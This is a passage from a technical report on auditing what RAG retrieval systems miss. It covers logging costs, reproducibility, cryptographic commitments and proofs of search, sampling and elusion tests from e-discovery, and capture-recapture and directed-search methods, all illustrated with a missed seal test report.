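The second check matters most for the later stages of exclusion, because it catches evidence that the retriever found but a summarising step or token limit later removed. It works only if the trace includes the final prompt. When a field is missing, AuditKIT reports "unknown" and leaves the check out of the average. Arora and colleagues point out that a tool can otherwise mistake an unrecorded field for an empty one and report a zero as if it had been measured.

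The first check needs someone to list the necessary evidence in advance, so the manufacturer can use it to confirm that a known crack report went missing, but not to discover a report it didn't know about. Ordinary quality scores can also hide missing evidence. Arora and colleagues read the code of other evaluation tools and found that those tools often calculate average precision, a common measure of ranking quality, by dividing by the number of relevant passages the system retrieved. If the eight relevant passages in the QX-417 read set ranked first through eighth, that method would give a perfect 1.0, while dividing by all forty relevant passages would give 0.2.

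### The cost of keeping every score

A compact row for one candidate takes about 28 bytes: eight for the passage's identifier, four each for its keyword rank, embedding rank, fused score and reranker score, and four for codes that mark where and why it dropped out. The 1,000 candidates for one query take 28 kB. A large service with a million queries a day would write 28 GB a day, or about 10 TB a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year of records would cost about $200 a month.

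The passages given to the model take slightly more storage. Ten passages of 800 tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, come to 32 kB per question. An operator that keeps snapshots can instead store a short fingerprint of each passage and look up the text later.

Storing scores for all 1,000,000 permitted passages would take 28 MB per question, or 28 TB a day for the large service. Keeping a year of these scores would cost about $200,000 a month. The manufacturer, with perhaps 5,000 questions a day, would store 140 GB a day, which is possible but hard to justify when almost every row describes a passage unrelated to the question.

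Saving snapshots of the index avoids most of this storage. The index holds 1,200,000 passages, each with about 3.2 kB of text and an embedding of 768 numbers at four bytes each. A full copy, including the search graph's links, takes less than 8 GB. If the large service saved one every night, plus about 4 kB per question for the query, its embedding, the permissions and the settings, it would add about 12 GB a day. With these records, it could recompute any passage's keyword or embedding score for any question. The operator also needs a log of changes, because a document added at noon and deleted at four would appear in neither nightly copy.

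The candidate log is still needed even when a run can be replayed, because it records what the system did at the time, while a replay shows what the saved components do now. If the two differ, either the operator failed to save something that mattered or somebody altered one of the records.

### Why a rerun can give a different result

The simplest cause is that the index has changed. New documents can displace old ones from the results, and they change BM25's rarity weights, so even an untouched passage gets a slightly different score. Passage identifiers can change too. Khurshid and Sehgal's system numbers its passages in sequence, which they acknowledge limits long-term reproducibility. If someone inserts a row near the top of a spreadsheet and indexes it again, an old trace may point to the wrong passage. Computing each identifier from the passage's text would avoid this problem.

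*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) presents ReproRAG, a tool that measures how much retrieval results vary between runs. The paper confirms that a RAG system can give different results for identical inputs, and that the difference often starts in the vector search. But it also finds that the core approximate search algorithms can be perfectly repeatable from one run to the next. This requires searching the same graph each time. HNSW assigns passages to its upper layers at random as it builds the graph, and the order in which they are added also affects the links. A search can therefore follow different paths through two graphs built from the same vectors. An operator who wants to replay a search should save the graph itself rather than plan to rebuild it.

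Hosted models are harder to deal with because the operator can't save a copy. If a provider updates an embedding model without changing its name, the same question gets a different vector and the search returns different neighbours. In their test, do Rosario and colleagues fixed the version of each language model. For their own company's product, they also checked the setting before every run and stopped if it had changed. They could not do the same for retrieval, since each vendor ran its own chunking, embedding and search.

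An operator can avoid some of this by saving the hosted model's outputs. A saved query embedding lets the operator repeat the vector search without calling the embedding model again. Saving a rewritten query or a hosted reranker's scores likewise avoids another call to the model that produced them. But a reranker usually receives only a few dozen passages, and the saved scores can't show how the old reranker would have scored a passage it never received.

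AuditKIT computes a fingerprint from the model, data and settings of each run, so users can tell whether two runs had the same configuration. Arora and colleagues warn that the fingerprint is "not a reproducibility certificate". In one of their small tests, a model answered three of five questions correctly under one serving program and all five under another.

Retrieval runs on the open web mostly cannot be replayed. Zhou and colleagues had reviewers open 200 pages, and the reviewers could not assess 14 of them: six were unavailable, four links led to the wrong page, and four pages were incomplete or behind a paywall. Zhou and colleagues had not saved dated copies, content fingerprints or the search location, and they accept that nobody can repeat their retrieval exactly. To replay a run, a web assistant's operator would need to have archived each page as the assistant read it, and would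 still have no copy of the search engine's index.

### Making later changes visible

The operator writes every record and keeps every snapshot described so far. If a seal fails and someone is hurt, the operator may prefer a trace showing that the test log was never retrieved. *AuditWeave* (2026) splits the auditor's problem into tracing the chain of evidence behind a conclusion and making sure that nobody has changed the record. Ansari similarly distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which shows that the report is true. None of the four companies in that survey offers retrieval logs that would reveal tampering.

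A log can be protected with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The operator includes the hash of each log entry in the next entry, so altering one entry changes every later hash. Because the operator could recompute them all, a recent hash has to be stored outside its control, with an independent auditor or in a public log that accepts only additions. Browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates, under a scheme called Certificate Transparency.

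The same idea works for the contents of an index. In a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each passage, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. Publishing the 32-byte root commits the operator to all 1,200,000 passages without revealing any of them. To prove to the engineer that page six was in the index on 3 March, the operator supplies the passage and the 21 hashes beside its path to the root, which total 672 bytes. The engineer recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. If the operator sorted the passages by identifier, it can also prove that a passage was missing by showing the two neighbouring passages it would have been between.

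Hashing doesn't protect against an entry that was false from the start. If an operator's software leaves the test log out of the candidate list and then hashes the list, the hash can expose later changes but not the omission. To rule out such an omission, the auditor needs evidence that the result follows from the committed index.

### Proving a keyword ranking

Database researchers worked on this problem well before RAG. *Authenticating the Query Results of Text Search Engines* (Pang and Mouratidis, 2008) describes how a search engine could return evidence with its top results so that the user can check them. A keyword index lists, for each word, every passage that contains it and how often it occurs there. The owner of the collection builds Merkle trees over these lists and signs the roots. Along with the results, the engine sends the parts of the lists it used and the hashes that tie them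 to the signed roots. The user then recalculates the scores.

The user doesn't need all the complete lists, because an upper bound on their scores can rule out passages that nobody has looked at. In the QX-417 search, twelve passages contain the part number. If we ignore differences in length and assume that the employee is allowed to read all twelve, each scores at least 11.5. No passage without the part number can score above about 8.3. The engine therefore only has to reveal the complete "QX-417" list and how often "seal" and "cold" occur in those twelve passages to prove that the other 1,199,988 don't belong in the keyword top ten.

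However, a contractor who checked the result using this kind of evidence would learn how many passages in the index mention the part and which ones they are, even if the permission rules hide some of them. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026) addresses authenticated search for embeddings. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *V3DB* that earlier schemes for approximate vector search mostly reveal similar details about which parts of the index a search accessed. Many owners of patents, licensed articles or personal files could not accept such disclosure.

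### Zero-knowledge proofs of vector search

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets someone check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. Here the index is private, and the commitment to it, the query's embedding and the list of results are public.

In Qiu and colleagues' V3DB, the operator publishes a commitment to each version of the index, answers queries as usual, and produces a proof only when someone challenges a result. The index groups vectors into clusters and stores them in compressed form. The proof covers all five steps of a search: measuring the distance from the query to the centre of each cluster, picking the nearest clusters, preparing tables for reading the compressed vectors, scoring every passage in those clusters, and keeping the best k.

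Proofs of this type need a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so sorting inside them takes a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues let the operator sort outside the proof. The proof then only has to show that the sorted list contains the same items as the original and that no omitted item scores higher than the last item kept. This and similar shortcuts made proving up to 22 times faster than encoding each step directly and reduced memory use by up to 40%. Checking a proof takes milliseconds.

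A cluster search can't find a close match in a cluster it didn't open, which is one reason most large systems use HNSW instead. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) provides a proof for HNSW. HNSW picks each step based on what it has just found, so it has no bound like the one for keyword search that would let a user skip the rest. The proof has to cover the whole walk through the graph, including each vector the search visited and each comparison it made. Atlas precomputes most of what depends on the size of the index, so the work per query depends on the length of the walk.

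| Test collection | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|
| SIFT1M, one million vectors | 0.8 seconds |
| BIGANN-100M, 100 million vectors | 2.0 seconds |

For the smaller collection, the proof is 16.5 kB and the user can check it in 40 milliseconds. SIFT vectors describe images and are shorter than most text embeddings, but Avramov and colleagues also tested a full RAG system and found no loss in answer quality.

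Proving every search would still be a burden for the large service. A million proofs a day at 0.8 seconds each would take 800,000 seconds, so the service would need about ten machines like the one in the test running day and night. If users challenged one result in a thousand, a single machine would finish the day's proofs in about 13 minutes. The operator would have to keep every index version whose results someone might still dispute. V3DB doesn't prevent the operator from refusing to produce a proof, although an auditor could learn something from a refusal.

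### What the operator can still get wrong

If the manufacturer used Atlas and the proof for the employee's question checked out, the employee would know that the embedding search ran as specified on the index the manufacturer had committed to. The proof would still be valid if the graph search never reached a relevant passage, because HNSW can miss passages even when it runs correctly.

A dishonest operator could exploit this before making the commitment by removing the links that lead to the test log. Its vector would remain in the index, but a search would be almost unable to reach it. Avramov and colleagues treat whether the index is well formed as separate from their proof, and they acknowledge that a different index can give different results. An auditor with access to the snapshot could detect the removal by running an exact search and comparing its results with the original list.

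The proof also starts from an embedding and doesn't cover the neural network that produced it, which Qiu and colleagues leave to other research. It doesn't cover a reranker either. Proofs for neural networks exist, but Ansari found that for the largest models they are orders of magnitude too expensive for a commercial service, and none of the four companies offers them. Fusion is easier to check, since anyone with the two ranked lists can redo the addition.

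Finally, no commitment to the index can reveal a file that never entered it. The cold-chamber spreadsheet would be missing from the snapshot, the Merkle tree and every proof based on them. To find it, an auditor would have to compare the list of files the index accepted with a list from outside the retrieval system, such as the file server's inventory.

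## Why documents nobody saw are hard to review, and what sampling can show

A saved index lets an investigator look up any excluded passage, but somebody first has to suspect that one is missing. People tend to judge from the information in front of them without allowing enough for what has been left out, which psychologists call omission neglect.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a diagram. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw it blamed the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism for a total of 39% of failures, and put 8% under other problems. Another group saw the diagram without those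 three branches. They should have put about 47% under other problems, but put only 14%.

Consumer researchers find much the same when people rate a product from a short description that omits important features. People often give extreme ratings and feel sure of them, even though sparse information should lead to moderate ratings and low confidence. Sunita Sah's *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving when a seller deliberately withheld information, although in theory a buyer should assume that a silent seller has something to hide.

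People who know a product category well are more likely to notice missing information. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues found that people were also more sensitive to missing information, and judged more moderately, when they were thinking in concrete terms (*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, 2014). The employee asking about the QX-417 seal has neither advantage if the files are unfamiliar and the assistant gives one fluent answer with nothing to compare it to.

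Evidence from document search is closer to the case of AI answers than evidence from cars and consumer products. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron of experienced lawyers who searched a large collection they knew well. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they were finding about 20%, which happens to be the recall of the ten passages behind the employee's answer.

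### The regress argument

Suppose the employee does become suspicious and asks for an audit. There is an argument that the audit can't settle the matter:

1. To learn what the system wrongly excluded, an auditor has to examine excluded passages.
2. There are too many excluded passages to read.
3. Something therefore has to select the ones the auditor reads.
4. Whatever selects them may share the ranker's blind spots.
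5. The auditor may therefore miss exactly what the ranker missed.

A second auditor could check which passages the first one selected, but would also need a way to select passages, which someone would then have to check, and so on without end. This argument is partly right.

### Why the candidate list is not enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, without further assumptions, an auditor can't tell from the candidates alone how many relevant passages were excluded. Suppose the auditor reads all 1,000 candidates and finds the 28 relevant ones. The auditor would find the same 28 whether none or all of the other 999,000 permitted passages were relevant. An upper limit on the number of missed passages that holds in both cases therefore has to allow for all 999,000.

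A sensible auditor would assume that passages about the QX-417 become rarer further down the ranking, and would extrapolate from the candidates to the rest of the index. The resulting estimate may well be good, but it depends on the ranker putting relevant passages near the top, which is what the audit was supposed to test.

### Reading everything

A person reading one passage a minute would need more than eight working years to read the million passages this employee may see. A language model could read them much faster. At 800 tokens per passage, it would process 800 million tokens, which would cost $80 at an assumed price of ten cents per million. That is affordable for one disputed question, but not for all 5,000 questions the manufacturer gets each day, which would cost $400,000 a day.

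The number of passages is less of an obstacle to auditing than it used to be, because a model can read them. But a person still has to check what the model flags. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a million irrelevant passages, the auditor would have about 1,000 false alarms to read, and would still not see the relevant passages the model failed to flag. If the model makes mistakes similar to the ranker's, the audit could miss the same passages the ranker did.

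Page six of the test report lacks the part number, so neither a person nor a language model reading that passage alone can tell that it concerns the QX-417. Anyone judging relevance needs to see the whole report. Otherwise, the audit may miss page six, as keyword search did.

Different search methods can also fail on the same material, though their blind spots overlap only in part. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding search, BM25 and a hybrid on a medical collection divided into topics. One topic had the worst results under all three methods, so switching methods would not have solved the problem. Another topic ranked among the best for embedding search but not for the other two.

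A biased selector is still worth using, because any relevant passage it finds among the filtered documents is a real omission, regardless of how the passage was chosen. But if it finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether no relevant passages were left out or the selector missed the same ones the retriever did. Automated probing, covered in the next section, has the same strength and weakness.

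### What a random sample costs

Random sampling breaks the regress because a passage's wording, length and position don't affect its chance of being selected, so the ranker's biases can't carry over into the sample. The drawback is that someone has to read many passages.

The excluded set holds 999,990 passages that the employee may read, and 32 of them are relevant. If an auditor draws n passages out of N, and M of the N are relevant, the chance of finding none is approximately

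P(no relevant passage) = (1 − n/N)^M

For a sample of 3,000, this is 0.997 to the power of 32, or 91%. The auditor would spend 50 hours reading and have a 9% chance of finding even one of the 32. Raising the chance to 95% takes a sample of about 89,000. (A common shortcut, which divides three by the share of relevant passages, gives about 94,000 because it ignores the fact that the auditor never draws the same passage twice.)

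Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 passages and finds no relevant ones. By the same formula, 997 is the largest number of missed relevant passages that would still leave at least a 5% chance of this result, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the system missed no more than 997. This guarantee is valid but nearly useless, because the model read only eight relevant passages and its recall could therefore be as low as 0.8%.

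A cleverer audit can't reduce the cost by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also worked out the smallest number of excluded passages that any audit must examine, even one that chooses each passage in light of the previous ones. Suppose the audit must show that fewer than m relevant passages are missing. It may wrongly give that assurance with probability δ at most, and it may fail to give it when nothing is missing with probability β at most. On average, it then has to examine at least

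(1 − β − δ) · N / m

passages when nothing is in fact missing. To see why, hide m relevant passages at random among the N. Until the audit happens to open one of them, everything it has seen is exactly what it would have seen in a clean index, so it must behave in exactly the same way. An audit that opens T passages has at most an mT/N chance of meeting one.

With both error rates at 5% and m at 32, the minimum is about 28,000 passages, compared with 89,000 for the plain random sample. Even the best sampling method could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the work.

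An auditor can reduce the sample further by assuming that all 32 missing passages contain the word "seal". If passages with that word are spread evenly, about 250,000 of the permitted passages should contain it, and a sample of about 22,000 of those would be enough. But the passage about a gasket that cracked in the frost doesn't contain the word, so the sample would miss it, as a keyword search would.

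The near misses are much richer in relevant passages, with 20 among 990:

| Where the auditor samples | Passages read | Chance of finding at least one relevant passage | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole excluded set | 3,000 | 9% | 50 hours |
| Whole excluded set | 89,000 | 95% | 1,480 hours |
| Near misses only | 150 | 96% | 2.5 hours |
| Beyond the candidate list only | 3,000 | 3.5% | 50 hours |
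| Beyond the candidate list only | 221,000 | 95% | 3,680 hours |

Any operator that stores its candidate lists can spare the time to read the sample of 150, or even all 990, which would take about two working days. Neither would give any information about the twelve relevant passages that are not on the list.

Spreading the sample over many questions doesn't help if relevant passages are equally rare for all of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that for RAG it may be more useful to measure the share of relevant material the system misses, and one of their methods does this by starting from relevant items. Suppose the manufacturer's repair department keeps its own list of past failures. An auditor could draw 59 of them at random, ask the system about each one, and check whether it retrieved the report. If it retrieved all 59, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer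 than 5% of such reports. This result applies only to the kind of failure that gets onto the list, and the list must not come from the system's own search results.

All these calculations assume that the operator fixed the search settings before seeing the labels and that the labels are correct. An operator who finds a missed report and changes the system to catch it therefore needs a fresh sample to test the change. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. If the auditor recognised only half of the relevant passages and found none in 3,000, there could still be up to about 2,000 missed passages.

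### How lawyers test the discard pile

Lawyers have faced this problem for years. In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to search its files and hand over the documents that respond to a request. Software often decides which ones a person will read or produce, and the rest form a discard pile, or null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of that pile. The elusion rate is the share of the pile that is in fact relevant, and it gives an estimate of recall:

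Recall = R / (R + E · D)

where R is the number of relevant documents the search found, E the elusion rate and D the size of the discard pile. The first two columns below come from worked examples by Ahmadia and colleagues.

| | Common topic | Rare topic | QX-417 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents or passages searched | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Discard pile | 900,000 | 491,500 | 999,990 |
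| Elusion rate | 5% | 0.67% | 0.0032% |
| Relevant items missed | 45,000 | About 3,300 | 32 |
| Relevant items found | 55,000 | About 6,700 | 8 |
| Recall | 55% | 67% | 20% |

An elusion rate of 5% does not mean that recall is 95%, though it is often read that way. The QX-417 search has by far the lowest elusion rate of the three despite also having the lowest recall, because almost nothing in the index is relevant to the question.

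The estimates can also be very uncertain. In the rare-topic example, reviewers read 1,500 discarded documents and found ten relevant ones. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 relevant documents as known, although that total is also estimated from a sample.

In July 2026, a federal court in California adopted an agreed protocol in James v. Cerebras Systems that sets a fixed limit on elusion. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes the case as a class action over the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. The protocol covers review by language models as well as older software. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that it requires sampling of the null set at 95% confidence, a maximum elusion rate of 3%, and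 logs of how the lawyers revised their prompts. The podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger adds that the margin of error is two percentage points and that the parties must report recall and precision. A sample of about 2,400 documents is enough for that margin, whatever the true rate.

A 3% limit may be reasonable when a tenth of the documents are relevant, but it is far too loose for the QX-417 question. The assistant could miss 30,000 relevant passages and still pass, and its actual elusion rate is more than 900 times lower than the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the model had read at least 75% of the relevant passages, an auditor would have to establish that it had missed no more than two. That would require a sample of about 632,000 passages with no relevant ones among them.

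### Disputes over elusion tests

Lawyers disagree about whether an elusion test is adequate even for lawsuits. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the discard pile of unread documents can overestimate recall. If a reviewer wrongly marks a relevant document irrelevant, it may never enter that pile, so the sample can't catch the error. ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. The review software company Relativity offers both tests, and its *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends the broader one to users who aren't sure which to choose.

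Sample size is also disputed. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* argues against any fixed number, because the right size depends on how many relevant documents the search found, how large the discard pile is, and what recall the parties want. No official standard settled such questions as of January 2021, when *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* noted that no recognised body certified the tools or the protocols for checking them.

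Many reviews also use two filters in a row, and a test of one may not cover the other. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings and then gave the matching documents to Relativity aiR, which uses a language model to decide whether each document is relevant. If each filter independently caught 80% of the relevant documents, together they would catch only 64%. A sample drawn from the language model's rejects would miss every document the search strings had already removed. A RAG operator who samples only near misses makes the same mistake.

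The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rate, and the court refused in an order filed on July 1, 2026. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that a party that wants to examine its opponent's search must point to a specific deficiency, and that the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444. This was close to a real-life version of the regress, because an elusion test is one of the best ways to find out whether documents are missing, and the court wanted evidence of a deficiency before it would order LinkedIn to disclose the results. The plaintiffs did have other options, such as arguing that particular search strings were too narrow.

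The Cerebras parties avoided this dispute by agreeing on terms in advance. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that they agreed to disclose elusion rates, compare results with and without a first filter, and let the other side sample the excluded documents.

Language models may be better at finding relevant documents than the people who check them. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which a language model found 96% of the relevant documents and human reviewers found about 55%. Three of the article's five authors work at Relativity, which sells such a tool, so they have an interest in the comparison. But if it is roughly right, human labels are a poor standard for judging the model. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without knowing the model's decisions, then recheck every document where they disagreed with it. Rechecking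 can correct a reviewer's mistake when the model was right, but it can't catch a relevant document that both missed, because they didn't disagree about it.

### Pooling and the documents nobody judged

Researchers who build test collections for search engines can't read every document for every question either. Their standard solution is pooling, in which they run several search systems, combine the top results into a pool, and have judges label only the documents in it. Scoring usually treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

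Suppose the manufacturer built a test this way and its pool contained 28 of the forty relevant passages. The current assistant reads eight of those 28, so its measured recall is 29%, while its true recall is 20%. A new assistant might read the same eight and all twelve relevant passages outside the pool. Its true recall would be 50%, but its measured recall would still be 29% because nobody had judged the twelve. On a measure that penalises irrelevant results, it could even score worse than the current assistant.

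Justin Zobel examined pooling in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). The pooled judgments appeared reliable for comparing systems, but they overestimated recall because the judges had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. That error may be acceptable to an operator choosing between two similar search engines, but not to an auditor who wants to know how much a system missed, because the auditor needs an accurate estimate of recall.

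The practice continues in RAG research. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), which tests search over messages from a chat app, assigns zero relevance to unjudged passages outside the candidate pool in its graded score. The test also wasn't independent, because the researchers tried 126 combinations of search methods and weights and picked the best using the same 100 questions on which they reported the results.

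### Estimating the unseen from overlap

Capture-recapture estimates how much a search missed without searching everything that was discarded. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to a count of fish entering a Danish fjord in 1896. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the population.

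Two search methods can take the place of the two catches. If they find n₁ and n₂ relevant passages, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

A common variant, the Chapman estimate, is usable even when there is no overlap:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose keyword search found 16 of the 28 relevant passages on the candidate list and embedding search found 20, with eight found by both. The simple formula estimates the total number of relevant passages as 16 × 20 / 8 = 40, which is correct. The auditor would have learned that about twelve were missing from the list without reading any of the 999,000 passages outside it.

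It worked because the two methods were independent in this example, so a passage found by one was no more likely than any other relevant passage to be found by the other. In the table, the number of distinct passages stays at 28 and only the overlap changes.

| | Keyword search | Embedding search | Both | Simple estimate | Chapman estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent methods | 16 | 20 | 8 | 40 | 38.7 |
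| Methods that favour the same passages | 18 | 24 | 14 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Methods that favour different passages | 14 | 18 | 4 | 63 | 56 |

In the middle row, the auditor would conclude that about three passages were missing instead of twelve. Real retrievers are likely to produce underestimates like this when some passages are easy for any method to find, for example because they are short and use the question's own words. Both methods find the easy passages, so their results overlap heavily and the formula gives a low estimate of how many are left. Passages that are hard for both methods to find don't appear in the counts. Two embedding models trained on similar data would probably produce a larger underestimate than a keyword search paired with an embedding model. That pair might even tend to find different passages, which would make the estimate too high.

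Some problems remain even when the searches are independent. Webster and Kemp calculated the estimates exactly and found that the widely used ones are often too small, even for the basic problem. They also found substantial errors in some published applications and showed that the right estimate depends on each searcher's strategy.

More searchers give more information. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) treats a group of classifiers or reviewers as repeated catches and counts how many documents exactly one of them found, exactly two found, and so on. In its simplest form, Chao's estimate of the number that nobody found is

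f₀ = f₁² / (2 · f₂)

where f₁ is the number found by exactly one searcher and f₂ the number found by exactly two. If several search systems together found the 28 passages, twelve of them once and six of them twice, the estimate would be 144/12, or another twelve. The formula allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but for that reason it is best read as a minimum. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, propose a similar use for literature searches, where the estimate tells a researcher when to stop looking.

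An operator can test such an estimate on a case where it knows the answer. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes software inspection experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents and had professionals look for them. The manufacturer could take a question for which someone had already found all forty relevant passages by hand and compare the estimate with that total. A close match would be reassuring only for questions of similar difficulty.

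### Sampling the questions

All of this concerns one question at a time. An operator usually wants to know how well retrieval works across the questions that people might ask, and then the choice of test questions can hide whole subjects. Klearman and colleagues treat the usual average score as a statistical estimate and work out its error. Divide the questions into groups by subject. Let wₖ be the true share of questions in group k, ŵₖ the group's share of the test, and μₖ the system's average score on it. The expected error is then

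Bias = Σ (ŵₖ − wₖ) · μₖ

Suppose a fifth of the manufacturer's real questions concern cold-weather testing. Recall is 30% on those questions and 80% on the rest, so average recall is 70%. If only 1% of the test questions are about cold weather, measured recall will be about 79.5%. Adding ten thousand test questions in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 70%.

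Such gaps are large in a standard benchmark. Klearman and colleagues sorted NFCorpus, a collection of about 3,600 medical documents with 323 test questions, into 326 subject clusters. Twenty-six of these clusters contained 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the questions. One of them, on immune cells and their functions, had 122 documents and a single question. Results also tended to be worse in the neglected clusters, so the average made retrieval look better than it was.

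The researchers then had a language model write new questions for the neglected subjects. The table shows the share of clusters that at least one question covered.

| Collection | Original questions | With generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 50.9% | 90.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 60.9% | 100% |
| SciDocs (science) | 89.2% | 99.7% |

How test questions are weighted can change which embedding model an operator buys. Klearman and colleagues compared models from OpenAI and Cohere on 1,000 resampled versions of the NFCorpus test. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time when every question counted equally and 63.3% when every subject counted equally. Weighting questions equally suits an operator whose test questions resemble what users ask, while weighting subjects equally suits one that can't predict the questions and wants to notice if any subject fails.

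Covering more subjects still leaves unseen documents within each one. Klearman and colleagues pool the results of an embedding search and a keyword search for each new question, and a language model judges which documents in the pool are relevant. The model never judges a document that both searches miss, so a system loses no points for failing to retrieve it.

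## Searching for relevant documents that a system keeps missing

Checking a random sample of the excluded passages can give a rough estimate of how many relevant ones the system missed, but it rarely finds the passages themselves. An estimate isn't enough to correct the employee's answer, which requires page six of the test report.

A directed search, by contrast, can find particular passages with little effort. It can't show how many relevant passages are left, but it does put an upper limit on recall. The model read eight relevant passages, so if a search finds five more, at least thirteen exist and recall is at most 8/13, or 62%. Each new find lowers the limit, though the true figure (20% in this example) may still be far below it. The search may also miss some of the same passages as the retriever, which is the problem described in the regress argument.

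### Asking about what the answer left out

Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe a directed search that JPMorgan Chase has tried on two of its own assistants. Nobody can list every relevant document in an index of 100 million passages. But a language model can often guess what else a full answer would discuss, and then check whether the index has anything on it. The method works as follows:

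1. Run the assistant as usual, and keep its answer and the passages it read.
2. Have a language model list the topics in the answer, then add any topics that appear in the passages but not in the answer. Also list the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
3. Have the model write five questions about topics missing from the list. Each must contain one of the listed names, numbers or dates word for word.
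4. Send these questions to the same retriever and take the top 50 passages for each, ignoring any already seen.
5. Have a model judge whether each new passage covers a new topic, covers a new part of a known topic, repeats something known, contradicts it, or is irrelevant. Only the first two verdicts count as gaps.
6. Add the new topics to the list and return to step 3. Stop when a round finds nothing new, after three rounds, or at 50 topics.

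Adding topics from the passages in step 2 matters because the model may have been given information that it left out of its answer. Without that step, the audit would wrongly count those omissions as retrieval failures.

For the QX-417, one of the new questions might be "Have customers returned QX-417 seals that cracked in winter?" The retriever and index are unchanged, but the new question has a different embedding and different keywords, so it retrieves different passages. The word-for-word rule keeps the questions specific. Removing it lowered recall by 8.6 points on one test collection and 4.2 on another, far more than removing any other part of the question writer.

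In one published example, a user asked for the county of a city that borders the capital of the state where Purrysburg is located. The assistant found that Purrysburg is in South Carolina but said it couldn't answer. An audit query about which cities border Columbia, the state capital, then returned passages about Forest Acres. A keyword search on the original question returned none of the four supporting passages in its first 500 results.

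The language model's training data probably included the fact that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. It would not include a manufacturer's unpublished tests, so the model's guesses about what is missing may be worse for those tests.

### What Re:CAP found

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on public collections with known relevant documents. They counted how many of the relevant documents it found were missing from the first 500 results of an ordinary search on the original question.

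| Collection | Passages | Relevant documents per question | Recovered documents outside the keyword top 500 | Outside the keyword, embedding and hybrid top 500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 5.2 million | 2 | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| MuSiQue | 21,000 | 2 to 4 | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | About 493 | 48.0% | 21.2% |

The percentages are shares of the relevant documents the audit recovered. On TREC-COVID it recovered only 22% of the relevant documents, so the 48% is about a tenth of all the relevant documents. On a fourth collection, which has 609 news articles, keyword search already returned every relevant document in its first 500 results.

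Reading further down the original results sometimes works as well as the audit. The audit did better on MuSiQue, where it found 90% of the relevant documents by examining 238 passages per question, while the first 500 hybrid results contained 77%. On HotPotQA, the audit's lead over keyword search was no longer significant once the keyword list reached 500 results. On TREC-COVID, the first 1,000 keyword results contained 33% of the relevant documents, compared with the audit's 22%. An operator with a stored candidate list of 1,000 passages should probably search that list before running new questions.

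The researchers also had three annotators compare 123 of the recovered documents, all outside the three top 500s, with the assistant's original answer. By majority vote, 78.9% of the documents contained relevant information that the answer lacked (95% confidence interval 71.5 to 86.2%). The annotators agreed closely. They worked for the bank but didn't know which collection a document came from or how the audit had judged it. In one published case, all three found new information in a document that the audit's judge had marked as a repeat.

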